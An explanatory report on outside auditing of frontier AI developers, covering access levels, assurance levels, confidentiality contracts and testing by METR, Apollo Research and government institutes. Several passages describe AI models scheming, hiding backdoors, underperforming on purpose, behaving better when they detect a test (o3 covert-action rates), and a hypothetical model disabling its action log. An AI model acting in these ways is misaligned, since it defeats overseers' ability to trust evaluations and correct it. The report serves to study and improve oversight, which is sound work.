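# Third-party audit access and disclosure records as indicators of frontier AI developers' accountability

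## What do audit access, disclosure and accountability mean here?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, how they were tested and what went wrong. Outsiders learn about this mostly in two ways. A company can disclose information, by publishing it or passing it to a regulator, and it can grant access, which means letting outsiders use a model, read internal records, question staff and take enough time to reach their own view. Both leave traces that an observer can log, such as a dated document, the name of an outside examiner, a gap in a published report or a request that the company turned down. Whether such a log indicates how accountable a company is depends a good deal on what one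 means by "audit" and "accountability", and people in this field use both words loosely.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition of frontier models as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It uses capability rather than computing power or spending because capability is more closely related to risk. The threshold rises as the best models improve, and a company whose models don't improve can fall below it. A log kept for several years will therefore not always cover the same companies.

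### Who examines the companies

Assessors are outsiders who examine developers' models or practices, and there are few of them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for studying how models behave and what happens inside them. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

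Governments do some of this work themselves. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for serious risks, often before release. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is on its third name. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a change that FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* read as a turn away from the word "safety" with the duties more or less intact. It is now, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the body that signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

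The American centre also shows that a developer can open its models to government testers without the public learning what they found. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Six months later the news agency AP, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader, operated on $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems perform. NIST is, however, taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its user.

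### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In everyday use, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and this narrower sense is more useful for keeping the terms apart. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. "Assessment" covers both evaluation and verification, at any level of rigour.

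The paper defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. The audit's purpose is to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both. For frontier AI, the paper's definition also requires the auditor to be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

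Suppose a developer states that its new model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An assessor who asks the model a few hundred laboratory questions and scores the answers is doing an evaluation. An assessor who checks whether the company ran the test it reported, on the model it released, and got the score it published is doing verification. An auditor goes further, using test logs, minutes and staff interviews to check whether the company did what its own written policy on biological risk, the law and good industry practice require. The outside standard matters because a company can pass verification with an empty claim, such as that it thought about safety before release.

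Audits in this full sense did not yet exist when Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. The closest example they found was METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and they rated that review at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three METR staff are among the paper's many co-authors, so the rating is not fully independent, but the paper is critical enough of the field in general that bias in METR's favor seems unlikely.

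Politicians use the word much more freely. Under the accord that leading AI companies reached with President Trump in September 2026, "independent auditors" are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That is a weak standard, because a model may work as intended even if thieves could copy it from a badly guarded server. The timetable is also odd. According to White House dates reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor who starts on time could assess a company against its own published policies or the law, but not yet against those standards.

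Loose use of the word "audit" has long caused trouble for financial auditors. The public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but the auditor has promised much less. Auditors call this difference the expectations gap.

### What the developers want assessors for

The large developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which assigns three functions to outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

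Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring, which the Forum thinks is most useful when a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold. The assessor may also check whether a test measured the right thing, without running the model. For example, success in a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system, might show real offensive skill or only an ability to solve puzzles. The assessor can also review the whole argument that leads from test results to the decision to release, looking for faults such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that this last kind of review relies on documents, which describe a safeguard's intended design but not how it performs under stress.

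Outside evaluators can make safety assessments more robust by testing the same claim with different methods. METR uses its own task suites to test how well a model can do AI research unaided, and adversarial testers use persuasion or trickery to try to get past a model's safeguards, as a criminal might. A conclusion is more credible if several independent parties reach it by different methods.

Supplementation means that the company brings in outside expertise or extra help, such as a biosecurity specialist who designs a test for the company's internal use. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims. This matters when counting outside assessments, because a company that names an outside partner may mean that the partner checked its conclusion or that the partner helped produce it.

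The Forum and the advocates of auditing disagree about how much access outsiders should get. The Forum would let developers choose when to call in an assessor and how deep the work should go, and would have them share only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to have access comparable to that of a trusted engineer inside the company. How much an assessor can see at each level of access is a separate technical question, but part of the disagreement is about whether developers or auditors should decide how an audit is done.

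### The documents and the contracts

Developers disclose most of their safety information in a few types of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards; some companies use the older name, model card. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Typically, the company first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk report is the developer's own argument about how dangerous its models are, including when only its staff use them. The law in some places now requires some of these documents; elsewhere, companies publish them by choice.

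Confidentiality agreements and redaction also limit what an audit makes public. A confidentiality agreement is a contract that forbids an assessor to repeat what it learned, or to publish without the company's consent. Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts vary between engagements and that neither regulators nor the public usually see the terms. Some system cards do not name the assessors. Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication. It can be justified, because a full description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Brundage and colleagues would accept a redacted public version if the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Someone keeping a log of disclosures can record a marked redaction, because it shows that something is missing, but a confidentiality agreement can prevent a report from appearing at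 all and leave nothing to record.

### Transparency and accountability

Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" only for information that a company makes fully public. Other texts, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also use the word for private reports to a regulator. The stricter usage suits this report better, and "disclosure" here covers both public information and private reports.

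*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a particular person or body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Mark Bovens proposed this narrow definition because people used the word for openness, fairness, efficiency and good conduct generally, so nobody could establish whether a given organisation was accountable. He had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition isn't limited to public bodies.

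Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, though not necessarily imposed, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. For him, consequences include fines, forced resignations, vetoes and career damage from bad publicity. The forum can also rely on others to impose them. Ombudsmen, for example, can usually only expose and recommend, and they leave it to parliament to apply pressure. On that reading, an assessor with no power to punish could still be part of an accountability relationship if a regulator or a board stood ready to act on its findings.

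Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence and allows an obligation to be informal or even self-imposed. A company might therefore claim to be accountable whenever it publishes something and prepares for the reaction. But publishing is not enough, because the definition also requires a specific forum that can ask questions and an actor that feels obliged to answer them.

Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability, because the forum judging an actor needs information to work with, but not as accountability in itself. For example, a developer might publish a system card stating that its model scored below the danger threshold on biological weapons. A biologist who suspects that the test was too easy can ask for the questions, but the company can ignore the request without consequence. The company has to answer for the same card if a regulator can demand the test logs, find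 the claim false and stop the sale of the model.

### Indicators and how they fail

An indicator is something observable that stands in for something that can't be observed directly, such as accountability. Possible indicators of accountability include the number of outside assessments in a year, the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its system card, and the share of access requests that a company grants.

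Some indicators measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from model testing, where questions about pathogens that are meant to gauge the ability to build a weapon may instead measure general knowledge of microbiology. A count of outside assessments has the same weakness if half the assessors only supplied expertise and examined no claims. The count may be accurate, so fixing this requires checking what each assessment was for rather than collecting better data.

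An indicator can also start out sound and become less reliable because people act on it. Brundage and colleagues use a version of Goodhart's Law which holds that once a metric becomes a target for compliance, people work towards the metric and neglect the outcome it was meant to capture. For example, a public ranking might give a point for naming an outside assessor. Before the ranking existed, a company that named one probably wanted its work checked. The ranking may still be a fair guide in its first year, but another company can later earn the same point by hiring an assessor for two days to examine a model that nobody is worried about, and truthfully naming that assessor.

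## How much can an outside assessor be allowed to see?

In a system card, a developer can use the word "access" for both two days with a finished product and two months with a model's internal states. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: what the assessor may do with the model, what the company tells the assessor about it, and how much time the assessor has. The paper compiles the options from published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on models that anyone can download. The deepest options come mostly from research on downloadable models, because outsiders can examine the internals of these models without asking the developer.

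### Access to the model

If a company gives no access before release, assessors can test only the commercial product, as any customer could, and the public already has the model by the time they find a danger. The product's safeguards hide part of what the model can do, and query limits may keep the sample too small to support a conclusion.

Black-box access lets the assessor send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but not look inside. A company that grants this access before release can still act on what the assessor finds. How much the assessor learns depends on which version of the model the company supplies. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the assessor can't tell whether the model is incapable of answering or was trained to refuse. A "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests, shows whether the model can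 answer and what a criminal who got past the safeguards would obtain. The company can also switch off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, so the assessor can see how much of the protection depends on them.

The raw chain of thought is the working text a model writes before its answer. An assessor who reads it can sometimes tell whether a model failed a task on purpose. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access too, along with access to checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved earlier in training.

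Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to change it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data that the assessor chooses, can bring out abilities that prompting misses and that safety training has suppressed. Log-probabilities show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word, so the assessor can measure some tendencies without waiting for them to appear in the output. The assessor may also see some activations, the numerical states inside the network as it processes a text. Attacks on these states can expose weaknesses that no one has found by prompting.

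With white-box access, an assessor can read and alter all the model's activations, see the gradients (which show how a small change to each internal value would alter the output), and train the model towards a goal the assessor chooses. The assessor can then look for signs that the model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it, or that it is holding back its abilities in a test. White-box access also helps assessors find backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave only when given a particular trigger. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that black-box tests would probably miss even basic backdoors, while white-box methods can often detect them.

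A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A company can allow white-box work without handing over a copy by running the assessor's analysis on its own servers and returning the results. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Labels for access levels are not standardized. Brundage and colleagues list chains of thought as an example of grey-box access in their glossary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has usage logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals. A company that reports "grey-box access" could mean any of these, so a useful record lists the specific permissions granted.

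### What deeper access is worth

The case for deeper access long rested on argument and scattered examples. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the benefit more systematically. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's depth of access to the audited model, query limit and size.

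How much it helped an auditor to see inside the model depended on the task. To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, the auditor needed more queries and gained little from seeing inside, because the outputs already contain the relevant information. Seeing inside was decisive when the auditor had to catch a company passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made.

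The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating lies from honest replies. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the network). They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average, although one of the four models was an exception.

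These results support asking for some access to a model's internals more than asking for full access. A good score can also easily mislead. When the detectors were tested on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. All the training lies came from models instructed to deceive, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction, which are absent when a model deceives unprompted. Better methods might do more with the same access, so the scores are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve.

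### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a company can share into four kinds: training data, the settings of the deployed product, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. For each kind they distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure.

Test results illustrate the difference between levels of access. At the minimal level, the company only makes claims about its results, such as that they don't contradict the assessor's, and the assessor has to take its word. At the substantial level, the company describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the assessor may notice that a reassuring result came from very few attempts. At the comprehensive level, the company shares the full reports and transcripts. The assessor might learn from these that the model failed a hacking exercise because its tools kept crashing, so the failure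 isn't evidence of how skilled it is.

The other kinds of information mainly help the assessor decide where to look. A list of the dangerous topics in the training data suggests which abilities to test for. The system prompt, a company's standing instructions to its model, can explain a refusal that would otherwise look like ignorance. The error rates of a safety filter show which attacks are worth trying.

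Assessors need enough time to use their access. In one to three weeks, they can mostly run tests they already have and find the obvious problems. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break, and repeat those with unclear results. Under the European Union's code of practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A longer period takes up more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. It also gives the company more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one the assessor tested.

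Generous access in one respect only partly makes up for tight limits in another. Access to log-probabilities can save time by reducing the number of runs an assessor needs, but an assessor with four days to review a thousand pages of documents will not read most of them. More documents also won't reveal a backdoor that can be found only by examining the model's internals.

From these dimensions Charnock and colleagues build three Access Levels:

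- **Access Level 1** combines black-box access with basic information. It includes a helpful-only version, raw chains of thought, the option of switching off classifiers, the system prompt and at least 20 working days.
- **Access Level 2** adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model samples its words, and a detailed account of the company's test methods.
- **Access Level 3** adds full activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data, complete internal reports and more than 20 working days.

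An assessor who spends a week querying the ordinary product doesn't reach even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer Level 2 with little security risk, but they regard Level 3 as experimental. They also allow a company to choose a different level for each dimension, so a single number can hide a short deadline or a lack of documents.

### The AI Assurance Levels

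Access Levels describe what an assessor receives. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence a reader may place in an auditor's conclusion about a company. The assurance level depends only partly on access, because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. The company may have an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than its well-guarded flagship product. It may relax a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public service well while leaving the weights on a poorly defended server.

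| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What a reader must still take on trust | Brundage and colleagues' view, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; chains of thought; some internal documents | Most of the company's own statements | The minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
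| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; records of computing use; any relevant employee or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; unannounced visits; several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Infeasible |

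An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor is vouching for little beyond the testing itself. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or a habit of publishing only favourable results.

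AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are not designed to catch a company that lies. A company could secretly train a second model and still pass an AAL-2 audit. At AAL-3, the auditor accounts for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run should show up as missing capacity. At AAL-4, which draws on arms control, the auditor assumes that the company will exploit every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level, for example, to check whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

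They guessed that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026, AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps by late 2027, the last two only if substantial investment began soon. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The scale is a reasoned proposal, and its claims about what each level can detect are predictions, not based on a history of audits that caught or missed real problems.

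### How many runs are enough?

Even with generous access, an assessor may miss rare behaviour simply by not running the model often enough. Suppose that, once in every 1,000 long tasks on average, a model switches off the log that records its actions. The chance that any one run passes without this happening is 0.999. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is

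1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is about 26% for 300 runs, so roughly three out of four assessors who did that many would truthfully report that they had seen nothing. It rises to about 95% for 3,000 runs.

The clean result from 300 runs still suggests that the true rate is probably below 1%, because the assessor would have had about a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour if it occurred once in 100 runs. How reassuring that is depends on how much people use the model. At a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means about 1,000 disabled logs daily.

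The number of runs depends on the terms of access. If the company's limits allow 60 long runs a day, a five-day engagement yields 300. Twenty working days yield 1,200, which raises the chance of detection to about 70%, and reaching 3,000 takes ten working weeks. In simple cases, log-probabilities can replace repeated runs. If a model would answer "yes" to a question once in 1,000 times, the assessor can read that probability from a single query. This doesn't work for a task with hundreds of steps, because the model's behaviour may depend on every earlier step.

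### Two engagements, one description

Two hypothetical companies each have a model with this fault. The first gives an assessor the finished product for five working days, with the safeguards on and the chain of thought hidden. The assessor receives a draft of the public system card and completes 300 runs. The second gives its assessor everything listed under Access Level 2 for 30 working days, with limits high enough for 3,000 runs.

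| | First engagement | Second engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, ordinary version only: below Level 1 | Grey-box, including versions without safeguards: Level 2 |
| Information | Draft system card: below Level 1 | Test methods, product settings, safeguard performance: Level 2 |
| Time | 5 working days: below Level 1 | 30 working days: enough for any level |
| Chance of seeing the fault at least once | About 26% | About 95% |

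Both companies can write that a third party tested the model before release. The first will probably add that the assessor found no sign of the fault, and the second will probably have to admit to it. A reader who compares the two system cards may well conclude that the first model is safer.

The second engagement is also no more than an AAL-1 audit, despite its much better access. The assessor looked at one model and didn't examine how the company makes decisions, so the findings are weak evidence about any other system the company runs.

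### Models that recognise a test

The sampling figures are valid only if a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this assumption is failing. Recent models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they seem to be in a test, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 3,000 runs can give a precise estimate that still understates how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

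Apollo Research has some direct evidence that an assessor's level of access matters. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor with ordinary query access can't make these edits.

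Reading the chain of thought is only a partial remedy, because a model may detect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, whereas the model put this awareness into words in 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants assessors to have access to activations, as well as to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. Some companies can also suppress a model's internal signals of being in a test, and Apollo Research asks that outside assessors be able to do this too. More generally, it wants outside assessors to have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that the outside assessors don't need it.

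The evidence is strong enough to cast doubt on a black-box test that finds no deception. It gives weaker support to Apollo Research's further advice that assessors should always assume a material effect, because the experiment with edited reasoning covered only one model. The argument also matters less for some other dangers. A model that gives correct instructions for making a weapon during a test has that ability, even if it detects that it is being tested. Activations alone would not settle whether a model is deceptive, since Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors performed badly on unfamiliar lies.

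Apollo Research has an interest in this question, since deeper access would make its own work easier. It wrote the piece with AVERI, the institute of Miles Brundage, who was lead author on the assurance levels. The proposal for parity between outside assessors and company staff is still hard to dismiss, because a company that decides its own staff need activations to judge whether a model is deceptive has conceded that queries are not enough.

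### The security objection

Companies have serious reasons to limit assessors' access. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards. Knowledge of the training methods could save a competitor years of work. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and a dishonest assessor could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. An assessor who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them.

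In one well-known leak, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in early 2023, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong reason not to distribute copies of the weights, but it is less relevant to arrangements in which the weights never leave the company's servers.

The most detailed attempt to sort these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025, which together involved 39 experts. The participants included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier developers, and some of them reviewed drafts. Google supported the project. The framework covers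 only closed models and excludes access by governments.

Its central product is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. A dash marks combinations the authors considered not applicable.

| Access to | Model theft | Copying of methods | Tampering | Safety bypass | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its term |
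|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
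| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The matrix replaces a general fear of access with specific risks, many of which have familiar remedies. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, logs of what each assessor does, isolated environments from which nobody can export data, and contracts that require assessors to destroy their copies. They also find that every kind of access carries some risk. Even if a company allows only queries, someone can use the model's answers to train an imitation of it.

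The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical, so the matrix can't show how often assessors have caused leaks. Some of its categories are too broad to settle the dispute over deeper access. The row for reading internals groups activations with weights, but its high rating for theft assumes that someone copies the weights. A company can't fairly cite that rating against an assessor who wants to view activations through a controlled interface, although researchers have shown that such views can sometimes help reconstruct parts of a model. Hurel and colleagues deliberately leave open how much access is sufficient.

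### Testing without sharing secrets

Assessors need to keep their test questions secret too. If a company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, by design or by accident, which would inflate later models' scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect both sides using a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory.

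The enclave first produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The company and the assessor each check this against the software they agreed on. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the assessor sends encrypted questions. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. In principle, neither party sees the other's secrets, and the computer's owner doesn't see either party's.

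Earlier trials used small research models. In the new pilot, assessors from AVERI tested a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unpublished questions about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions.

The protection was incomplete. The engineers couldn't open all of Google's code to inspection, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave, so the assessors still had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. The model fit on a single processor, whereas the largest models need many. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

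The pilot also dealt with only part of the access problem. The assessors kept their questions private, but they didn't examine the model's activations, and assessors can't use an enclave to interview staff or find out why a company approved a release. For confidential documents and conversations, Brundage and colleagues suggest older methods from company mergers and other sensitive work, such as supervised reading rooms, company-owned laptops, and teams in which each member sees only part of the material.

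*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access permits more scrutiny and that secure facilities can support it. It also describes a gap between the facilities that are possible and those that exist. A company that refuses a request on security grounds may therefore be right that its present systems are not secure enough, yet still be at fault for not having built better ones. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds its records, and that an independent body settle disputes over what counts as justified.

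## What access did companies give up to September 2026?

Companies began letting outsiders test their models before anyone had defined levels of access. METR's first model evaluations, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, date from March 2023, when METR was still a team within a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but no way to fine-tune them. The team never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that reliably judging the released model's dangerous abilities would require the testers to work with the final version and fine-tune it themselves.

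Some people nevertheless took METR for an auditor, and METR later corrected them. It described the two engagements as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, so logging them as audits contradicts METR's description. A confidentiality agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the two companies what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release.

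METR lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks 12 as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models whose developers did not participate. No reports appear between the first pilots and August 2024, a gap of nearly 17 months. The label "partnership" is little guide to the terms. In February 2025, METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before release. According to Charnock and colleagues, that is enough time for an assessor to run its existing tests but little else.

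### Testing against a release date

In April 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it tested them "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It expected more effort to bring out better performance, so its scores are best read as a minimum. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR also acknowledged that its set-up would not have detected some kinds of harmful behaviour, though it thought such behaviour fairly unlikely.

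The Financial Times had reported that some testers got less than a week for safety checks on an upcoming major release. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reported that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR's remark concerns how much the tests could reveal. It doesn't confirm the newspaper's report, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI gave METR less time than for earlier models. Published start and end dates would have been more useful than the word "short".

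Apollo Research tested the same two models for deception by examining what they would do in set scenarios. This makes the work an evaluation, although The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* called it an audit that OpenAI had commissioned.

### Government testers

The British and American government institutes got more access from OpenAI than most private testers did at the time. The American institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. NIST said then that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

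OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse, and access to the chains of thought of the models that monitor users. It also switched off individual safeguards on request and disabled the system that bans abusive accounts, so the testers could keep attacking when a real attacker would have lost access. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its defences and let the institute attack them again.

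The American centre did narrower work in July 2025. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which let it study how the system was built, and it later tested the released product for security flaws. It found two, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The public learns about the terms of access largely from the companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts, Britain's AI Security Institute and NIST referred readers to the companies' websites for details. OpenAI even relayed the institute's conclusion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The institute says such work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems, and neither purpose requires it to publish anything.

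### What the contracts allowed

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with private assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. One excerpt allows the assessor to use its work in research and academic publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential material includes the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model and, under another excerpt, the terms of the contract itself. Under a further excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets.

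Under these terms, an assessor who found a serious danger in an unreleased model could tell OpenAI but could not warn anyone else without permission. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a much broader ground for objection than confidentiality, since a company can call almost any unwelcome finding inaccurate. OpenAI approved several critical reports, and it deserves some credit for publishing the clauses. However, the excerpts are illustrative and don't show which assessor signed which version.

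OpenAI also described outside reviews in which the assessor runs no tests. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results and collecting their recommendations. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR, which took part, published a summary of its advice (METR, 2025).

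### Reviewing a company's own argument

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR applies the same approach to a company's whole case that its models are safe enough. The assessor reads the company's argument together with evidence the public can't see, asks questions, and publishes an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The assessor needs candid answers from the company but little or no new access to the model.

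METR first used an "assurance checklist" with OpenAI in its evaluation of GPT-5. The company confirms or qualifies each assumption the assessor wants to rely on. For example, it may have to confirm that nobody trained the model to hide an ability, that the chains of thought the assessor read were not altered, and that the company never saw the model underperform on purpose. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

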